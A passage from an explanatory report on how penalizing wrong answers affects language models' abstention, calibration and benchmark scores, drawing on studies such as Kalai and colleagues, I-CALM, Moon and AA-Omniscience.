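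Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a set of graded answers shows that the model was right only 55% of the time when its confidence was 80%, a developer can replace the 80% with 55%. No such correction can separate right answers from wrong ones if they all come with the same confidence.

A model can also answer despite a useful sign of doubt. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement between these answers was a good reason to doubt them.

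### Four frontier models under a stated penalty

The Nature article contains the best-known test of stated thresholds. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and told the models with each question how much credit they would receive for abstaining. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and repeated the test with the two-answer check described earlier, which turns inconsistent answers into abstentions.

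The table shows the scores for L = 1. Each is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the two-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and raising the threshold made them abstain more in all cases but one. They also responded when the prompt said abstaining would earn nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

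However, the models didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the two-answer check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that gets a share c of the questions right and a share w wrong scores c − Lw, where L is the penalty. This score is negative exactly when the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, c/(c + w), is below the threshold, L/(1 + L). All four models were therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered when the threshold was 75%, and on fewer than 90% when it was 90%.

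Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the 75% target. With no instruction about scoring, it got about 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. If it had replaced five of every 28 wrong answers with "I don't know" and kept all its right ones, it would have scored slightly above zero at L = 3.

Kalai and colleagues call these results strong overconfidence. This describes the behavior fairly, but its cause can't be determined from the scores. A model might overestimate its chance of being right, or it might have a reasonable estimate and fail to compare it with the threshold. The two-answer check raised every model's score at every penalty using only the model's own answers and its judgment of whether they agreed, which shows that some useful information had been going unused.

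### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. The study tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompt gave the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed the model to abstain, and told it to maximize its expected score. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, which imply confidence thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

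The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, for which the paper gives its main results, neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

A model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages 0.80 points per question when the penalty for an error is 1 point and 0.40 when it is 5, so it has little reason to abstain at those penalties. But it averages −1.60 when the penalty is 25 points and −9.10 when it is 100. At these higher penalties, the model should abstain on the doubtful questions if it can identify them, and on every question if it can't. Either way, its abstention rate should have risen sharply, unless it was almost certain of answers that were often wrong.

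Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer. That seems too strong, because four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose in the experiment Kalai and colleagues published in Nature. The results may differ because Kalai and colleagues used more recent models and asked about obscure facts, where doubt is more common than in school mathematics. They also worded the scoring as credit for abstaining instead of points lost for errors, though that seemed to matter little.

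### Paying for abstention

The difference between rewarding abstention and penalizing errors is central to the experiments in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026). I-CALM is a prompt with three parts: an instruction to state confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles about truthfulness, humility and responsibility. In the main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and an abstention earned 0.4. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, where p is the probability of being correct, so the threshold is 70%.

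The questions came from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge that includes many little-known subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess, to check whether the withheld answers were mostly wrong.

The next table compares I-CALM with a plain request for an answer. The error rates are calculated from the reported coverage and the reported share of given answers that were wrong.

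| Model | Coverage, plain prompt | Error rate, plain prompt | Coverage, I-CALM | Error rate, I-CALM | Share of given answers that were right, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 52% | 56% | 20% | 65% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 44% | 71% | 23% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 66% | 45% | 23% | 49% |

The error rate fell by roughly half for Gemini and by more for GPT-5 mini and Llama. All three models were also more likely to withhold an answer that would have been wrong than one that would have been right. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The figures were 50% and 12% for Gemini, and 69% and 19% for Llama.

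Even so, none of the three followed the announced terms. Each was right on less than 70% of the questions it answered, so it would have earned more by always abstaining, which would have earned 0.40 points per question. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21.

Zong and colleagues then tested GPT-5 mini with extreme point values. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points raised the threshold from 70% to more than 99%, but about 42% of the answers the model gave were still wrong. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, that share fell to about 29%.

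The model was clearly more sensitive to the reward, but it wasn't calculating the best policy there either. If abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, the best policy is never to answer. GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. It seems to have treated the numbers as a general hint about how careful to be.

The request to state a confidence also mattered. When Zong and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model became worse at choosing which answers to withhold. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had even less predictable effects, cutting coverage to 70% for Gemini, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama.

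### Does abstention follow the number in the prompt?

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon used the same scoring instruction as the Nature article and ran the main tests on 12 versions of four open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), with 1,000 short factual questions.

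On half of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though a higher threshold should make a model abstain more often.

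The abstention rate with the extra line could have stayed flat even if the model was following the threshold. A model with less than 50% confidence in nearly all its answers should abstain on them at every threshold, and an abstention rate of more than 90% leaves little room for an increase. But four other open models had more room, abstaining on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

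Individual decisions provide stronger evidence. A model that abstains on a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 75%, because confidence below 50% is also below 75%. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. The wording of the threshold might change the model's confidence, which could explain some of these reversals.

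Moon also tried to remove the need for self-assessment. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model only had to compare two numbers to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037.

The models did somewhat better at the comparison when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, with the average rising to 0.18. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the answer present. But on ordinary questions with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could apply a probability supplied in the prompt, but this ability had little effect on decisions about their own answers.

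One weakness of the probe is that some of the models' responses depended about as much on their own view of the answer as on the stated probability. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher, and it tested models much smaller than the commercial systems in the Nature article, which did respond to the threshold. One of Moon's larger models, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.33 at L = 3 under the plain scoring rule, well above zero. So not every model fails to comply, and failures may become less common as models improve.

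According to Moon's summary, earlier studies of large models also found that they respond only partly to stated thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. That seems too cautious, whereas the frontier models in the Nature article were not cautious enough at high thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, has a causal effect on it. A model's confidence can therefore influence whether it answers even when the stated threshold has little influence.

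### Stated confidence and other signals

If models apply thresholds badly, a developer could have a separate program apply them instead. The model would supply an answer and some measure of confidence, and the program would withhold the answer if that measure was below the threshold. This guarantees that the threshold is applied, but the result still depends on the measure's discrimination and calibration.

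The simplest measure is the confidence the model states in words, which can be badly inflated. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, when no reported accuracy reached 30%. These models claimed near certainty for answers that were mostly wrong. The figures date from mid-2025, and the exam is deliberately hard. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence under I-CALM was off by about 15 percentage points on the questions it answered, compared with 31 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 50 for Llama-3-8B.

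Low calibration error is not enough to make a model useful. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples of models that always state 0% confidence. The first is always wrong, so its calibration is perfect. The second is always right and never hallucinates, but its calibration is the worst possible. Any threshold above 0% would make both models abstain from every question, which is the right result for the first but would withhold the second's correct answers.

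Developers with access to a model's internal numbers can also measure its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Zong and colleagues compared this signal with stated confidence on Llama-3-8B, using each to select the same number of answers, about 45% of the total. Neither signal did well. Stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with 57% of its selected answers wrong, compared with 61% for word probabilities. But it was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 56 percentage points on the selected answers, compared with 45 for word probabilities.

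The comparison with the model's own decisions was mixed. At equal coverage, 32% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when they were selected by stated confidence, and 36% were wrong when the model decided for itself which questions to answer under I-CALM. The two methods were almost equal for Gemini, while Llama did better with its own choices, getting 52% wrong instead of 57%. The paper reports that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% over the best alternative. That figure averages a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the improvement comes from Llama, the weakest model.

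Agreement between repeated answers is a third kind of signal, and the gains from the two-answer check suggest that it helps even the strongest models. It also takes more computation, because the model has to answer twice and compare the answers. Signals inside the network may help too, as the classifier that read the Commit-Abstain Circuit did on unanswerable questions.

Moon gives the clearest estimate of what remains once calibration and compliance are no longer problems. Moon showed a model its own answer in a new conversation, offered "True" and "False" as options, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". Moon then used graded answers to convert this probability into a more realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right. A separate program gave the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold.

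This produced the behavior that the prompt alone had not. The 12 small models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and their answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time. But they scored only about 0.18 per question at an error penalty of L = 1, 0.05 at L = 3 and 0.01 at L = 9, so at a high penalty they gained little over declining every question. If their confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they would have scored about 0.47 at every penalty, because they had the right answer to about 47% of the questions. Most of that gap comes from imperfect separation, since the correction had dealt with the overall level of confidence and the program applied the threshold exactly.

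The correction also depended on which graded answers it was fitted to, and it could fail on a different set of questions. In Moon's main results, those answers came from the same set of questions the models were tested on. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75% and scored below zero. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the correction made the models cautious but did not push their scores below zero.

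Facts that change over time may cause the same trouble. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the 22 questions the report covers accurately, but sometimes presented outdated information as current. The test didn't measure calibration, but a correction fitted before a policy changed would leave a model too confident about that policy afterwards.

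### Does training for reasoning make abstention worse?

Most recent frontier models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to reason at length before replying. Mohamadi and colleagues found that these reasoning models were no better than others at recognizing uncertainty or taking a penalty into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty, and in some cases accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

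Mohamadi and colleagues connect this with the finding that models abstain less well after this kind of training, even when they acknowledge the uncertainty in their written reasoning. They cite several studies for this, including AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) of whether models decline questions that have no answer. Similarly, in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, training that rewarded only accuracy nearly eliminated refusals.

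This evidence may not apply directly to thresholds, which depend on how well a model judges its own answers, not on whether it spots unanswerable questions. The four models in the Nature article were also reasoning models, and they did adjust how often they abstained according to the stakes. So reasoning training doesn't necessarily stop a model from responding to a threshold. The more likely cause is a reward that gives nothing for abstaining, which developers can change without giving up reasoning.

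Other parts of training can change a model's level of confidence without affecting discrimination. Moon compared versions of the four open models before and after preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply that people or other models prefer. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose in all four, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then rescaled each model's probabilities with a single adjustment, which removed most of the difference in calibration. Preference training had barely changed the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For these models at least, it had mainly inflated confidence, which can be corrected using graded answers.

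### Would penalized tests select better-calibrated models?

A supporter of penalties can accept all these failures and still defend the proposal. A benchmark penalty only has to give better scores to well-calibrated models, so that developers have a reason to build them, and it can do this even if today's models are poorly calibrated. In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues argue that fixing the main scoreboards would encourage developers to adopt methods of reducing hallucination, including existing ones.

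The Nature results support part of this reply. Penalized scores show that a frontier model does worse at L = 3 than it would by never answering, which accuracy alone would not reveal. They also favor a known remedy, the two-answer check. The check lowers accuracy when the prompt doesn't mention scoring, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the prompt states the scoring rule, the check raises the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where it serves to choose the better of two guesses.

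But a penalized score also rewards knowledge, which can outweigh good judgment about when to answer. At L = 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.46 without the check and GPT-5 scored 0.30 with it. Gemini was ahead mainly because it could answer far more of the questions. A developer could respond to these scores by adding knowledge and leaving the model's confidence unchanged. That would reduce errors, but it would do little for the questions the model still gets wrong.

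A high penalty can also favor models that stop answering. In Moon's tests, all 12 models scored between −1.08 and −0.23 at L = 3 under the plain scoring rule. Adding the line about "I abstain" brought the average to about 0.03, but the models then answered just 9% of the questions and still did not follow the threshold, so the higher score doesn't show better judgment.

Testing each model at several penalties makes this easier to detect. The table shows the average score per question for three policies on the 100 questions from the start of this section, half with an 80% chance of success and half with a 20% chance.

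| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Abstain on everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Follow the stated threshold | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A model that follows the threshold outscores both a model that never answers and one that always guesses at L = 1 and L = 3, but it only ties with the first at L = 9 and with the second at L = 0. A leaderboard with a single severe penalty could therefore favor models that never answer, while one that covers a range of penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would reward models that adjust to the penalty. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers, because a model can do well on one of these measures and fail on another.

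There is fairly good evidence that developers could improve penalized scores if they had a reason to. Stated confidence, repeated answers and corrected self-assessments all carry some information about which answers are wrong, and models often fail to use it. The benefit would be largest at moderate penalties, where a model can earn points even if it only roughly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. At a threshold of 90% or more, current signals may justify very few answers, at least in small models. These experiments did not study developers choosing between models based on penalized scores, so it is still a prediction that such scores would lead to better calibration.

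## How many right answers are lost for each error avoided?

A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. Suppose a cautious version of a model gives 5 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the original. If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty for an error is also 1 point, the cautious version gains 20 points by avoiding errors and loses 5 by withholding right answers. If the penalty is only a tenth of a point, it gains 2 points and still loses 5.

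In general, if caution costs c right answers and removes e wrong ones, the score changes by Le − c. Caution therefore pays only if

L > c/e.

The ratio c/e is the number of right answers lost for each error avoided. In the example, it is 5/20, or 0.25.

Of the c + e answers that the model withholds, a share c/(c + e) would have been right. Equivalently to the condition above, withholding them raises the score exactly when this share is below the confidence threshold t. In the example the share is 20%, well under the 50% threshold that goes with L = 1. Over-abstention can therefore be measured, since the model abstains too much on a group of questions if more than a share t of the withheld answers would have been right.

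As a baseline, a model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones loses an average of 1.5 right answers for each error avoided if it withholds answers at random. It should lose fewer if it has any usable sign of doubt to decide which answers to withhold.

### Each further error costs more to avoid

A model's answers can be ranked by confidence, and the model allowed to give only those above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage, the share of questions answered, and the number of wrong answers rises with it. If confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, a graph of wrong answers against coverage would stay flat until the right answers ran out and then rise steeply. If confidence carried no information, the graph would be a straight line. Real models fall in between, with a curve that gets steeper as coverage grows, so the first answers they withhold are mostly wrong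 and later ones are increasingly right.

In Moon's experiment with 12 small models, a separate program applied the threshold to corrected confidence estimates. The results give points on such a curve. The counts below are per hundred questions and come from Moon's rounded averages. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Threshold applied | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per further error avoided |
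|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 47 | 53 | – |
| 50% | 46 | 33 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 17 | 14 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

The first step removes 40 errors and loses 14 right answers. The last removes fewer than 3 errors and loses about 10 right answers. These ratios are roughly what the theory predicts. Withholding answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right should lose between 1 and 3 right answers per error avoided, and withholding those with a 75% to 90% chance should lose between 3 and 9.

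The average number of right answers lost per error avoided can hide a higher ratio for the last increase in the threshold. Going straight from no threshold to 75% loses 33 right answers and removes 50 errors, or about 0.7 right answers lost per error avoided. At L = 1, that is better than answering everything, but a 50% threshold is better still. A break-even penalty therefore shows whether a threshold is better than none, but not whether it is the best one.

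### What the two-answer check costs

The two-answer check in the Nature article makes a model abstain when two of its answers to the same question disagree. Kalai and colleagues report scores with and without the check for prompts that don't mention scoring. Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the accuracy gives the error rate, so we can use the published scores to calculate how many right answers are lost for each error avoided. The table shows percentage points of all SimpleQA questions.

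| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Lost per error avoided | The same, if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

The fourth column also gives the break-even penalty, at which the check leaves a model's score unchanged. With L = 1, the check raises the score of all four models, and it would still do so with a penalty of only 0.6 points per error. With accuracy-only grading, it never raises the score. The published scores are rounded to whole percentage points, which matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, whose true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.4.

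Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers for each error avoided because it had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to remove. The check wasn't bad at finding its errors. Compared with withholding answers at random, the check cut the number of right answers lost per error avoided to about a fifth for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, to a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5, and to two-fifths for Grok 4. A more knowledgeable model will tend to lose more right answers for each error avoided, even if its judgment is just as good.

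The check raised the share of given answers that were right from about 72% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 53% to 75% for GPT-5, from 51% to 71% for Grok 4, and from 55% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.5. Of the answers it removed, between 19% (GPT-5) and 34% (Gemini 3 Pro) would have been right.

Prompting can avoid errors with a similar loss of right answers. The coverage and error rates Zong and colleagues reported for I-CALM on PopQA imply about 0.27 right answers lost per error avoided for GPT-5 mini, 0.36 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 0.19 for Llama-3-8B.

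Whether it is worth losing 0.2 or 0.5 right answers for each error avoided depends on how bad an error is. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. The ranking implies that L is greater than zero, but not that L is greater than 0.53.

The calculation also assumes that an abstention does the user no harm. If the user loses time or has to look elsewhere, abstaining should score less than zero. Suppose it costs k points. Withholding a right answer then loses 1 + k, and withholding a wrong one gains only L − k, so caution pays if

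L > k + (1 + k)c/e.

With k = 0.2, the break-even penalty rises from 0.53 to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.23 to 0.48 for GPT-5. For Gemini 3 Pro, an error then has to be nearly as bad as a right answer is good before the check is worth using.

### GPT-5-mini compared with itself

A high abstention rate can be misleading. For example, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues let it answer freely, but on 1.5% when they told it to guess.

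Its usual caution reduced right answers by 5.8 points (from 21.8% to 16.0%) and wrong ones by 55.9 points (from 76.7% to 20.8%), so it lost about 0.10 right answers for each error avoided. If the instruction to guess changed only whether the model answered, the answers it normally withholds would have been right about 9% of the time. This is an estimate, because the instruction may also have changed some of its answers. But the estimate would have to be far too low for the model to be abstaining too often under any of the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose.

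The model abstained on 63% of questions but still answered too often. Of the answers it gave, 57% were wrong, which is why its score at L = 1 was below zero. Whether an abstention rate is too high depends on the answers the model would otherwise have given.

The comparison with o4-mini gives nearly the same ratio. GPT-5-mini lost 4.6 points of right answers and avoided 56 points of wrong ones, or 0.08 right answers lost for each error avoided. Two models usually differ in knowledge as well as caution, but knowledge seems to matter little here, because GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both were told to guess. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5-mini's greater readiness to abstain.

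In an earlier version of the comparison, published in OpenAI's September 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 52% unanswered. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and left 1% unanswered. The newer model had 2 points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones, so it lost about 0.04 right answers for each error avoided. Its abstention rate is 11 points lower in the post than in the Nature article, perhaps because the two runs used different settings. In both runs, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

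### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

SimpleQA results are usually reported as accuracy, but a newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalizes errors in its main score. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models.

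The models have no web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to make it clear if they don't know an answer, because that is better than giving a wrong one, but it doesn't say how much better. In the terms used here, the rubric is only partly open. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is

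100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions).

This is a penalty of L = 1, with partially correct answers scoring zero, like abstentions. When the test launched, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

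The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right:

incorrect/(incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often a user would see a wrong answer. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 60 has a rate of 25%, although it makes twice as many errors.

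The next table converts results from the original question set into shares of all questions. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' later results, and the others come from Jackson and colleagues. The scores at L = 3 and most of the error rates are calculated from rounded figures. "Neither" combines abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | "Hallucination rate" | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
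|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | −50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | −54 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but it makes fewer errors than GPT-5 and gets far more questions right. It rarely abstains, so nearly all the questions it can't answer correctly become errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku gets few questions right but makes the fewest errors. GPT-5.5 scores much higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku at L = 1, but at L = 3 their scores are nearly the same, and a program that always abstained would score higher than both.

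A model can become more cautious without losing much accuracy. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, which implies that it got about 40% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33, which implies about 22% wrong. The newer model gave about one percentage point fewer right answers and 18 points fewer wrong ones. Better knowledge may have made up for some of the right answers lost to greater caution, so the ratio of one right answer lost to 18 errors avoided describes the net change for users who switched models, not the effect of abstaining alone.

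Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This suggests that knowing more facts and knowing when to abstain are partly separate abilities. The leading model varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. A single estimate of right answers lost per error avoided, measured over all 42 topics, may therefore be wrong for a hospital or a law firm.

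### How current models compare

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong.

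Choosing Carbon over Fable therefore means about 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones, or 0.54 right answers lost per error avoided. Carbon is the better choice on this test if an error is more than about half as bad as a right answer is good. Carbon's lead grows with the penalty L. At L = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. At L = 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130.

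About 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, excluding partially correct ones. Carbon's result shows that a model can meet a 90% threshold on a hard test while still answering more than half the questions correctly. In the Nature experiment, all four frontier models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the two-answer check. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress.

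Avoiding the last few errors loses more right answers per error. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 4%. But its net score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46. That means Argon gets at most about 48% of questions right, with about 2% wrong. Compared with Carbon, it gives at least 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions and avoids only two or three errors, so it loses about 4 or more right answers for each error avoided. Argon would be the better choice only if the penalty for an error were at least about 4 points. These are different models rather than two settings of one, but the curve from Moon's experiment shows the same pattern.

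Press coverage can confuse these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate close to the one Artificial Analysis lists for Argon. It also describes a Grok model's 22% rate as the share of questions on which the model hallucinated, which would be true only if it had got none right.

Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines nine evaluations. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A prominent general leaderboard therefore now gives some credit for abstaining, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues want. But because of the hallucination rate's unusual denominator, the formula can also reward a model for withholding right answers.

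Out of every 100 questions, Fable got 68 right and 22 wrong, and 10 were neither. Its hallucination rate is the 22 wrong answers divided by the 32 questions it didn't get right, or 68.75%. Accuracy contributes 6.80 index points and the hallucination rate 1.56, for a total of 8.36. If the model withheld one of its right answers, accuracy would fall to 67%, but the hallucination rate would also fall, to 22/33. The components would then contribute 6.70 and 1.67 points, so the total would rise slightly, to 8.37, despite the lost right answer. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because the same change would lower it by one point.

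### Hard tests and ordinary questions

None of these results shows how often a model would abstain in ordinary use. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult and includes, for example, a question about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many developers and kept a set that was hard enough. They warn that their groupings of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for easier or harder questions.

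Results also depend on tools. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, while many people use chatbots that can search. According to OpenAI's post, some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, which leaves few errors for them to avoid by abstaining. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't predict how often it would decline to answer users' questions.

Easy questions can also change how many right answers are lost for each error avoided. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which 100 are as hard as SimpleQA and 900 are easy enough for the model to get 98% right. Suppose that on the hard questions the model is as cautious as GPT-5-mini was, losing about 6 right answers and avoiding about 56 errors. If it never abstains on an easy question, it loses 0.10 right answers for each error avoided and abstains on only about 6% of all questions.

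If the model also abstains on 2% of the easy questions, chosen at random, that adds 18 abstentions, nearly all of which would have been right answers. The ratio of right answers lost to errors avoided rises to about 0.4. If it abstains on 10% of the easy questions, the ratio rises to about 1.6. Caution that helped on the hard test would then lower the score at L = 1. The number of right answers lost in ordinary use depends heavily on these unnecessary abstentions, and a test made up of hard questions offers few chances to observe them.

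Other experiments give mixed evidence about false alarms. The ten small open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied abstained on 32% of answerable questions, which would be unacceptable in a chatbot. The 11 frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested typically abstained on less than 1% of school mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the prompt announced a penalty. That left almost no room for false alarms, but these models also barely reacted to the penalty. A model that had learned to respond to penalties might behave differently on easy questions.

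Measuring this trade-off for ordinary users would require a sample of real questions with known answers, including many that the model normally gets right. A developer could then run the model with and without the added caution and count how many right answers and how many errors disappear. WildBench, one of the benchmarks in the Nature survey, uses real user requests, but its ten-point quality scale doesn't provide those counts.

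## What happens when the penalty is built into training?

A three-way training reward uses the same scores as a penalized leaderboard: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. On a leaderboard, a harsh penalty can only lower a finished model's score, but in training it affects what the model learns from the start, when the model may still be bad at the task. If the penalty is too harsh at that point, the model can learn to abstain on everything before it learns to do the task.

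### How a three-way reward works

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model replies to the same question several times, and a grader scores each reply. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

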